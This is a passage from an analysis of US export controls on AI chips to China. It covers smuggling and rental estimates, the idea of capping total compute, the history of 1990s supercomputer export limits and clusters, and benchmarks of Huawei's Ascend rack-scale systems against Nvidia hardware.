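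The most useful year for testing substitution is 2024, when the H20 was on sale and ran the same Nvidia software as the H100. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought about 159,000 H100-equivalents into China that year, mostly as H100s and H200s.

Prices help to explain why. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In three smuggling cases with resale prices listed by Epoch AI, an H100-equivalent cost about $50,000, so smuggled chips were the cheaper source of arithmetic even with the markup. The H20 was cheaper for memory bandwidth, at about $12,000 a chip. It therefore looks like a good substitute for the H100 in generating text, but a poor one in training.

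Buyers treated legal H20s and smuggled chips as partial substitutes. During the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI noted that black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban.

SemiAnalysis has since published a larger estimate. Dylan Patel, Doug and colleagues wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* on 12 November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the models Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The firm repeated the figure on 4 December in Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026). Tom's Hardware converted the figure into a chip count in *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, which implies one kilowatt per chip.

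The figure comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can check only part of the evidence. The December article relies on trade statistics. Chinese customs recorded 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded sending to China. The totals differ because China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrive through other countries. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, but acknowledge that the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

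Juniewicz's earlier analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found the same pattern on a smaller scale in the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries, which was generally legal before this November's remote-access rule. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

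Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. An Nvidia audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Rental is weaker evidence than smuggling. Companies everywhere rent computers to avoid building data centres, and a legal rental carries none of a smuggler's risks. Still, the rentals show that Chinese firms would rather use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia than rely entirely on what they can buy at home.

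### Enforcement, software and Beijing's choice

When more of the restricted chips reach China, the evidence that buyers want them is stronger, but critics can reply that the limit has then done less to reduce China's total computing power. If Grunewald is right about the share, the controls have held back Chinese developers much less than a comparison of legal chips would suggest.

Much of this may be due to weak enforcement. Epoch AI's central assumption was that authorities and journalists detect only about a quarter of smuggling. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China. Grunewald described a recurring pattern in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has an obvious use for. Better enforcement could make the existing thresholds bind more tightly, but it would not stop anyone from combining permitted chips.

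Another possible explanation is that most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12 per cent faster than Nvidia's in peak 16-bit speed but didn't threaten Nvidia's dominance, partly because CUDA is more efficient and more widely supported. A Chinese company that smuggles Nvidia chips instead of buying Huawei's may therefore be doing so to avoid rewriting its code.

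That probably explains some of the reluctance to use Huawei chips, especially for training, but not the smuggling of H100s in 2024, when the H20 ran the same software. According to AI Proem's *Part 2*, Nvidia's software, networking and reliability are hardest to replace in training, while work on running finished models is already moving to Huawei. Software also mostly needs to be rewritten only once, so this obstacle should shrink as more developers switch.

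The Chinese government's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a desperate shortage. It restricted H20 imports after Washington lifted its own ban in July 2025. McGuire said this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then allowed H200 exports, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of the chips have entered mainland China since. American licence conditions may partly explain the low number, but Beijing also seems willing to leave its AI companies short of chips for a while to secure customers for Huawei.

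## The case for controlling totals, and the precedent of supercomputer export limits

Critics and defenders of per-chip thresholds argue largely about how many chips a buyer can get, which the thresholds do not set. A third view holds that both sides are wrong to focus on the individual chip, and that a government worried about total computing power should limit the total.

The argument is simple arithmetic. A buyer's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all its chips. If the buyer has N chips, and none has a TPP above c, then:

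aggregate TPP ≤ N × c

A per-chip ceiling of 4,800 TPP limits a thousand chips to a total of 4.8 million TPP, and a million chips to 4.8 billion. Lowering the ceiling limits the total only if something else limits the number of chips, such as a foundry's capacity, the buyer's budget or a legal quota.

Ansari (2026) makes a related criticism in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which surveys 20 technical mechanisms for enforcing rules on AI hardware. Ansari argues that American chip controls assume officials can stop restricted buyers from "aggregating lower-performance chips" but provide no way to do so. This is slightly too strong, because the controls include a density test and add up the chips on one board, but neither rule stops a buyer from linking ten thousand boards. Ansari proposes hardware that could meter or restrict a chip's use, rather than a simple quota, though engineers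 have yet to develop much of it.

The United States has faced this problem before. For decades it restricted exports of fast computers, and in the 1990s buyers learned to link slower ones.

### From named machines to a formula

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s an American company needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study commissioned by the US government, that this policy had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War. Personal computers opened the first gap in the policy. Manufacturers around the world made millions of them, and in January 1985 Washington removed controls on basic models such as IBM's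 PC-XT.

In 1984, when supercomputers still had few makers, the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

MTOPS was the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP). Like TPP, CTP used peak speed and adjusted for bit length, so that a 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds of a 64-bit one. Unlike TPP, it covered a whole computer:

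CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the adjusted speed of each processor, starting with the fastest, and C is a discount that depends on how the processors connect. When processors shared memory, each one after the first counted at 75 per cent. For processors with separate memories, the rate fell from 75 per cent for the first few dozen to 30 per cent beyond the 256th, and links slower than 20 megabytes per second reduced it further. A machine with 256 identical fast processors therefore counted as about 130 processors with adequate links, and about 70 with links half as fast.

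The old formula had a sum and a networking term, both of which today's basic chip test lacks. But the sum covered only one machine. Exporters rated each computer when they sold it, and a buyer could link several afterwards.

### A limit that followed the market

Goodman and his colleagues proposed a way to test whether any speed limit made sense. They estimated the speed below which governments could not realistically control the spread of computers, based on how many units companies made, how large the machines were, how easily users could expand them, and how many makers and sales channels there were. They then looked for important military uses that needed more speed than this floor. A limit could work only if it fell between the floor and the speed those uses needed.

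The first study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 and a group of battlefield uses at about 10,000, which left a workable gap between the floor and those uses. But the study projected that the floor would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. It also gave little attention to clusters of separate computers, which it described as hard to control and to rate with a single number, and it called for further study. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), the sequel by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, found hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

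The government kept raising the limit. Most of the values below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service history.

| Announced or in force | Limit | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer in the US–Japan agreement |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same definition |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Licences for China, Russia and 48 other countries |
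| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS civilian, 6,500 military | Licences for the same group, with small changes in membership |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS civilian | As above |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | As above |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | As above |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | As above |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | As above, under a new formula |

Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Officials based it on what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 190,000 MTOPS limit matched a popular server with 32 processors.

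Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), objected that this method ignored what the computers could do for a foreign military. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's report justifying the 28,000 limit mentioned only 22 military uses, while an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to that speed.

### Clusters

The same audit called the whole system "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines. Universities and laboratories had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The audit included a photograph of one at a research centre in India, which was in the same restricted group of countries as China. The year before, a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox had reported that Chinese users were already combining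 lower-end computers. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

Livermore's analysts also found that a cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that linking the machines added 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The analysts thought this would matter less in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. Some military problems did not divide well among computers, and for those a limit on single machines could still help.

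GAO collected 12 ideas for improving or replacing the system, and most did not deal with clusters. One idea was to count processors, but specialists could not agree on what a processor was. A standard benchmark would have measured real performance, but computer makers could design around it. Licensing network equipment would have addressed clusters directly, but factories in many countries already made it. Industry representatives thought governments could control only some high-end, proprietary equipment whose buyers depended on the vendor for support.

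By January 2001 President Clinton favoured ending the controls, partly because nobody had found a meaningful standard. A 1998 law required him to keep them, and the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal in 2003.

### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement took effect on 24 April 2006, after the United States and 39 other countries had agreed on it in the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), is also a sum over the processors in a computer:

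APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which makers of special-order supercomputers used, apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. A computer built from ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it hit the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83 trillion.

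The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the choice. CTP had rated cheap machines with mass-market processors as equal to vector systems, which the bureau considered far more important for national security. Officials had looked at formulas that included memory or interconnect speed, but those were hard to define or required more confidential data from vendors. The bureau also acknowledged that Chinese clusters of ordinary computers already ranked among the world's 500 fastest systems.

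APP did not solve the clustering problem. A note to the formula excludes processors joined by a local network from the combined calculation, so a thousand office computers on such a network have no combined score. Officials still required a licence for special equipment that connected computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but they exempted ordinary network adapters. In effect, they stopped trying to limit commodity clusters and kept control of the machines that clusters could not easily replace.

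Even that narrower limit had to be raised. The president reported increases to Congress in February 2011 and June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, respectively.

### How far the comparison holds

Supply is the most obvious difference. Ordinary processors were sold in shops everywhere, so no government could have limited how many a laboratory bought. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain for AI chips as "extremely concentrated". By the 1995 study's criteria, AI chips are easier to control than personal computers because they have fewer sources, although their small size makes them easy to smuggle.

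Having few suppliers is also not enough to make export controls hold. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* concluded that China and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources, and that the machines they built themselves were probably limited. American companies therefore had a strong position in finished supercomputers when clusters began to undermine the controls, but this did not help because anyone could buy the parts of a cluster. Nvidia's dominance would help just as little if Washington licensed weaker chips in unlimited numbers.

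The economics have also changed in favour of those who defend thresholds. Clusters of ordinary computers had "dramatically driven down the cost" of fast computing, in McLoughlin and Fergusson's words, so a Chinese laboratory might have wanted one even without export limits. Today's substitute usually costs more, as the H20 does for training, so a buyer who can choose freely has little reason to use it.

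Many of the old military jobs also needed a fixed amount of computing power. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and a few years later a mass-produced Pentium chip had about four times that power. Once ordinary computers could do such a job, export limits could not prevent it. Some dangerous uses of AI may also need only a fixed amount of compute, but the amount a leading developer needs to compete at the frontier keeps growing.

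Interconnect quality mattered in both periods. CTP discounted processors with slow links, and the clusters of 2000 lost most of their advantage on problems whose parts had to exchange data constantly. AI training can be divided among chips even though they must exchange data often, so there are fewer important jobs that a cluster can't do. Network equipment was too common to control in 2000, whereas the main obstacle for the United States now is that Huawei designs its own.

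The precedent is also a problem for the third view, because CTP was already a total. It added up the performance of the processors in a machine, and buyers got around it by combining machines. Buyers could similarly get around a cap on each data centre by using two, or a cap on each company by setting up subsidiaries. A limit on totals has to apply at a level where combining the units is too slow to be worthwhile, or where officials can count all of them.

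Even supercomputers were difficult to count. The 1998 law required American officials to check on fast computers after their export to countries such as China and Russia. China had allowed no such checks before that year. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 inspections were outstanding, though some concerned computers too old to need a licence any more. The official also said that China had refused access to some advanced machines. AI chips are far more numerous, and American inspectors have no comparable right to visit clusters of Chinese-made chips.

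A raw total can also overstate a cluster's performance. GAO warned against multiplying one computer's MTOPS by the number of computers in a cluster, because this ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. Aggregate TPP has the same flaw because it leaves out utilisation.

### Four questions that divide the three views

The critics are right only if networks can link weak chips together, the extra power is affordable, and enough chips exist. A shortage of networking, power or chips alone would make per-chip thresholds effective without a quota for as long as it lasted.

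Even if the critics are right about everything else, the case for controlling totals depends on whether a government can enforce a better measure. Officials would have to decide what to add up, find the chips, and stop buyers from moving the excess to places the count doesn't cover.

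## What rack-scale systems of weaker chips have achieved

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best-documented attempt to make up for weaker chips with more of them. It is a rack-scale system, meaning one or more racks of chips sold and run as a single computer. Twelve racks hold 384 Ascend 910C chips, and four more hold the switches that link them. When the machine drew wide attention in spring 2025, Nvidia's nearest equivalent was the GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell-generation chips.

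### More speed for about four times the power

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that each Ascend chip has about a third of a Blackwell chip's performance, and that Huawei uses five times as many chips to compensate. The speeds below are in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) for dense calculations in BF16, a 16-bit number format.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
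|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed (petaflops) | about 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity (terabytes) | 49 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

The speed and power figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, and the memory totals follow from the individual chips' specifications. Each 910C contains two dies. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of these chips in scientific computing, lists 64 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 378.9 trillion operations per second for each die. The peak for the whole machine is therefore 291 petaflops, so the usual figure of 300 is slightly high.

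Published estimates of the CloudMatrix's disadvantage in energy efficiency range from 2.3 to 2.6 times. The formula is:

efficiency penalty = power ratio ÷ speed ratio

Tom's Hardware's figures give (559 ÷ 145) ÷ (300 ÷ 180), or 2.3. Patel and colleagues give higher estimates, 2.5 in their text and 2.6 in their subtitle. If the peak speeds are the same in every case, the estimates differ only in their power figures.

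| Published penalty | Power ratio behind it | CloudMatrix power if the NVL72 draws 145 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 3.9 | 559 kilowatts |
| 2.5 | 4.1 | about 595 kilowatts |
| 2.6 | about 4.3, working backwards | about 630 kilowatts |

The disagreement is therefore over roughly 70 kilowatts in a machine that draws around 600. How the buyer uses the machine matters more. Patel and colleagues put the penalty at a factor of 1.9 per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 per unit of memory capacity, so it is smaller for work that depends on memory.

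The efficiency penalty for Huawei's machine is larger for some training. Nvidia's chips support FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, which doubles the NVL72's peak to 360 petaflops. The 910C supports 8-bit integers (INT8) but has no FP8 hardware, so developers who need floating-point numbers have to use 16-bit formats, which limits Huawei's machine to about 300 petaflops. That makes it slower than the NVL72, and its efficiency penalty rises to 4.6 based on the 559-kilowatt figure.

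### Running a finished model

The speeds above are theoretical peaks. The most detailed measurements of AI inference (running a model after training) come from Huawei. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, tested the machine with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers worked for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI start-up, and ran the tests in Huawei's cloud.

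The researchers used 256 of the 384 chips and split them between the two stages of answering a request. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can read memory. Six groups of 16 chips handled prefill, and the other 160 chips handled decode together. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it contains many specialised parts called experts. The researchers placed one expert on each of the 320 dies in the decode chips, and the machine's fast internal network carried tokens between them.

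The model was converted to INT8 to double the chips' speed, and it lost little accuracy. Across 16 benchmarks it scored about the same as DeepSeek's official service, for example 90.8 against 91.1 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

The researchers compared their results with figures others had published for Nvidia's H100 and H800, and did not run those chips themselves. SGLang, in the table below, is an open-source program for serving language models.

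| Chip and test | Prompt tokens per second, per chip | Generated tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |

A 910C thus did about 90 per cent as much work as an H100 at both stages. The paper's claim to beat Nvidia is based on tokens per unit of peak speed. The 910C scores higher on that measure because its peak at 8 bits is only about 76 per cent of the H100's. The higher score is good evidence that Huawei's software and network waste little of the chip's capacity, but a buyer replacing H100s would still need slightly more 910Cs.

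Some of the numbers are partly hypothetical. The abstract's figure of 6,688 prompt tokens per second assumes that work divides perfectly evenly among the experts, and the measured figure is 5,655. In decode, the software guesses an extra token at each step to save time, and both the Huawei and H100 results assume that 70 per cent of these guesses are right. The decode tests also used different settings. The H100 handled 128 requests at once and took about 56 milliseconds per token, whereas the 910C handled 96 and took 49.

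Each chip produces much less in total when users need faster answers. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, each chip's output fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538, because the chip could serve only eight requests at a time.

The 910C does well here partly because its memory is nearly as fast as the H100's, at 3.2 terabytes per second against 3.35. But the H100 dates from 2022. A Blackwell chip in the GB200 NVL72, which was on sale when the paper came out, reads memory at 8 terabytes per second. The paper doesn't test against Blackwell, but on bandwidth alone, each Blackwell chip would replace about two and a half 910Cs in decode.

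According to Tom's Hardware, a Huawei scientist said the paper was meant "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem". That is a reason to treat the exact ratios with some caution, but later commercial use supports the general finding. In June 2026, Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference while struggling with training. By November, at least one leading open model was serving users on around 100,000 Chinese chips, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

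Racks of weaker chips already substitute for stronger chips in inference, and a company that needs more capacity can add machines. It is much less certain how many Huawei chips it takes to replace one current Nvidia chip.

### Training a model

Training is harder because thousands of chips have to finish each step together. Developers usually report utilisation as MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs, excluding calculations the chips repeat to save memory.

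*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu team trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at an MFU of 30.0 per cent, up from 18.9 per cent in an earlier set-up with about 4,000 chips. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. Each chip processed about 60 per cent more tokens because better software more than made up for the difficulties of running a larger cluster.

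The engineers faced three main problems. Chips spent too long exchanging data, memory ran short, and some experts received far more work than others. They reorganised the exchanges to make better use of the fast links inside each server, moved some data temporarily to the servers' ordinary memory, and shifted experts between chips as demand changed. They also simulated about 10,000 possible model designs to find one that suited the hardware. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), about a smaller Huawei model, reports a 35 per cent relative gain in MFU from similar software improvements.

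The DeepSeek-V4-Pro project in Shenzhen shows most clearly how the time is spent. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, covers the post-training of this 1.6-trillion-parameter model on CloudMatrix machines. Post-training adapts a model after pretraining, the longer first stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that the Shenzhen government had announced in June the full post-training of DeepSeek's model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. This was probably the same project.

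With the publicly available recipe, the Shenzhen team got an MFU of only 11.67 per cent. A profile of one training step found that communication took up 52.2 per cent of the chips' running time. Huawei's fast network handled the traffic between experts well, and that traffic accounted for less than 8 per cent of the total. The chips lost far more time combining partial results and waiting for data from the previous stage of the calculation.

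The calculations were also inefficient. One routine, which works out how to adjust the model's attention mechanism, took 17 per cent of all computing time while leaving the chips' arithmetic units mostly idle. The step also launched more than 200,000 small programs, over half of which finished in under 20 microseconds. The team rearranged the work, merged many of these programs, and built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest ones. MFU rose to 34.22 per cent, nearly three times the starting figure, which showed that the first attempt had fallen far short of what the hardware could do.

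China Telecom used more chips for a smaller model. Its Xingchen AGI Lab reported in *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) that it had pretrained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. The engineers found the 910C strong at matrix multiplication but relatively weak at other arithmetic and in memory bandwidth. They therefore gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, which raised training speed by about 10 per cent. In tests on 1,024 chips with very long documents, software changes cut the time per training step from 36.4 seconds to 24.5.

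These step times show progress, but they don't measure how much of the hardware's capacity the team used. In a live broadcast, the developers said that the 910C had started at 60 per cent of the training efficiency of Nvidia hardware with the same computing power, and that tuning had raised this to 93 per cent. They also said that their clusters were available more than 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent when Meta trained a Llama model on more than 16,000 Nvidia chips, and that recovery from a failure now took minutes instead of three hours. 量子位 reported these figures but also co-hosted the broadcast, so its report is not an independent check.

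The same team was more candid about its next model, which has about a trillion parameters. At one point that model had a lower training error than the 285-billion-parameter version but did worse on tests. The engineers traced this to small numerical differences between training and inference, which had not visibly harmed the smaller model, and had to align the calculations layer by layer. Data that had caused no trouble before also made the larger model's training unstable. The developers complained that nearly all academic experience is with Nvidia's CUDA software, so they had to reproduce each step themselves.

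### Frontier-scale training

The strongest recent example comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that Meituan had built the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 without any Nvidia hardware. China Telecom had already trained models of 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters entirely on Ascend chips, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which it wrote with Huawei.

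Parameter counts can make projects with mixture-of-experts models look larger than they are. China Telecom's model has 285 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The number of chips is a better guide to scale. If each card holds a complete 910C, China Telecom's 8,192 cards have the peak 16-bit speed of about 6,300 H100s. That is less than half the peak speed Meta had for the 2024 Llama run that China Telecom's engineers chose as their comparison.

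Most Chinese developers were still moving towards domestic chips this year. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported in June that a growing number of laboratories were trying Chinese chips for earlier phases of training. In September, analysts told the Associated Press that Chinese training still often relied on American chips (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). DeepSeek's failed training run, which ChinaTalk linked to the company's work on Chinese hardware, helps explain why developers are cautious about training on domestic chips. A failed training run can waste months of work, which is a much greater loss than the requests dropped when an inference server fails.

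### What an MFU figure can hide

An MFU of 34 per cent on Ascend chips is higher than some recent results on Nvidia's, although Nvidia's B300 still does nearly twice as much useful work per second as the Ascend 910C. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 per cent for steady pretraining on the B300, or 18 per cent on average when the slow periods after restarts are included. At 21 per cent of its 16-bit peak, the B300 performs about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 260 trillion for a 910C at 34 per cent.

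Based on peak speed alone, a buyer would expect to need three 910Cs for each B300. These two results suggest that two might be enough, but this is a rough indication at best because one job was post-training and the other was pretraining. The comparison does show that the ratio of peak speeds can overstate how many weaker chips a buyer needs, partly because faster chips are harder to keep busy.

Developers don't all calculate MFU in the same way. The Beam team left out the core attention calculations, which made up about 2 per cent of its total. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training methods on Huawei's machines, includes them. Its MFU figures also imply a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second for each Ascend processor, about 7 per cent below the die figure in *Ascend to Science*. Using the lower peak raises the MFU for the same work by about 7 per cent.

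The uncertainty is greater for the 910B, the 910C's predecessor. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that Huawei has never published specifications for the chip, and uses an outside estimate of about 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. *Ascend to Science* gives 295 trillion. The Pangu team designed its model around the 910B. If it calculated its 30 per cent utilization from the lower figure, utilization would be only 22 per cent using the higher one.

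Even with these doubts, the training evidence shows that weaker chips can train large models. Several teams have done it, with utilisation in the same broad range as on Nvidia hardware. Besides more chips and electricity, substitution required considerable effort from each team to rewrite software, and some also designed the model around the hardware. None of these runs shows that China can match the largest American training clusters.

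### The Atlas 950 and 960

Huawei's newer machines are much larger, and its newer chips have circuits for the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats FP8 and FP4. A manufacturer can double or quadruple its headline speed just by quoting it for a shorter format. Nvidia quotes speeds this way too. Its GB200 NVL72 rack has a peak of 180 petaflops in BF16, but Nvidia also advertises 1,440 petaflops for the same rack, using FP4 and a technique for skipping zeros.

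In his September 2025 speech, Eric Xu announced an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips and a peak of 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in FP8, or 16 in FP4. This September, Huawei said that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, as TechNode reported. Huawei also presented the Atlas 960, a supernode with the same FP8 peak and 4,096 of its next chip, the Ascend 960. It plans to release the two versions of that chip in the first and third quarters of 2027, so the Atlas 960 has been announced but not released.

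The table below compares the systems at 8-bit precision. The CloudMatrix figure is for integers, and the others are for FP8. The Nvidia figures come from the company, which scheduled the Vera Rubin NVL72 for the second half of 2026.

| System | Year | Chips | Peak at 8 bits (exaflops) | Peak per chip (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 2025 | 384 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 0.36 | 5 |
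| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 2026 | 8,192 | 8 | 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | about 1.2 | about 17 |
| Atlas 960 supernode | planned for 2027 | 4,096 | 8 | 2 |

Huawei has increased the size of its systems much faster than the speed of its chips. The Ascend 950 adds FP8 support but is slower than the 910C at 8-bit operations. If its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as on most AI chips, an Atlas 950 has about 4 exaflops in BF16. It uses 21 times as many chips as a CloudMatrix 384 to reach 14 times the speed. The Ascend 960 doubles the 950's speed, which only brings it to about the TPP of the four-year-old H100.

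Meanwhile, Nvidia's chips have improved a great deal. At 8-bit precision, matching one Nvidia chip took about three Huawei chips in 2025 and takes about 17 in 2026, if Nvidia's Vera Rubin meets its specifications. Matching one of the Blackwell chips that most Nvidia customers have now takes about five Huawei chips.

In 2025 Xu said that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming rack. This is correct at FP8, but it compares 8,192 chips with 72, and a customer could match that computing power by buying seven Nvidia racks. The Atlas 950's advantage is that far more chips share the fastest links, which is valuable only to the extent that those links work well at that size.

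Some headline figures can't be converted for comparison because they don't state a precision. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips scale to 120 exaflops, with no precision given. That many chips would reach about 30 exaflops at the Ascend 960's FP8 speed, and probably 60 at FP4. The rest might come from skipping zeros or from joining several clusters.

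### What Huawei has installed

Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes. If each has all 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 chips, with the combined peak 16-bit speed of about 300,000 H100s, and would draw about 560 megawatts at full power. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was more than twice the supernodes' combined computing power. The supernodes belong to many customers, so their total is a poor guide to the largest training run that any one customer could attempt. Huawei has not shown how heavily the machines are used.

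Huawei has begun renting out its newer chips abroad. It opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei said it had designed the service to keep a training job running for 40 days and to recover from failures within 10 minutes, and claimed 20 per cent higher token throughput than its previous generation of infrastructure. The service has been open abroad for less than a week, so these are still design goals and company claims.

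The launch may be consistent with Shilov's report that Huawei had shelved its global chip rollout because it couldn't meet demand in China. A cloud service lets Huawei earn money abroad without shipping many chips, and the company can limit how much capacity it offers.

### The missing independent test

All the inference and training results for Ascend chips in this section come from Huawei, its partners or organisations that use its machines. These results may still be accurate. The Shenzhen team, for example, published an embarrassing starting figure and a detailed account of what had gone wrong. But developers tend to publish the runs that worked after months of tuning, and rarely describe the ones they abandoned.

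A fair test would have an outside laboratory train the same model to the same quality on an Ascend cluster and on Nvidia machines from the same period. The laboratory would record the total time, including failures and restarts, and the electricity used by the whole installation. Each side should be allowed to use its best number format, because requiring BF16 for both would hide one of Nvidia's main advantages. For inference, the laboratory would need to set the same response time for both systems and use real requests, so that it could measure how evenly the work divides among chips and how many guessed tokens are correct instead of assuming these figures.

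Such a test would also need at least a few thousand chips, since the problems China Telecom described appeared only when its model grew. Testing inference costs much less. A laboratory outside China could now rent Ascend 950s through Huawei's overseas service and run an open model on them, although it would have to trust Huawei's power readings.

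## How far interconnects can stretch

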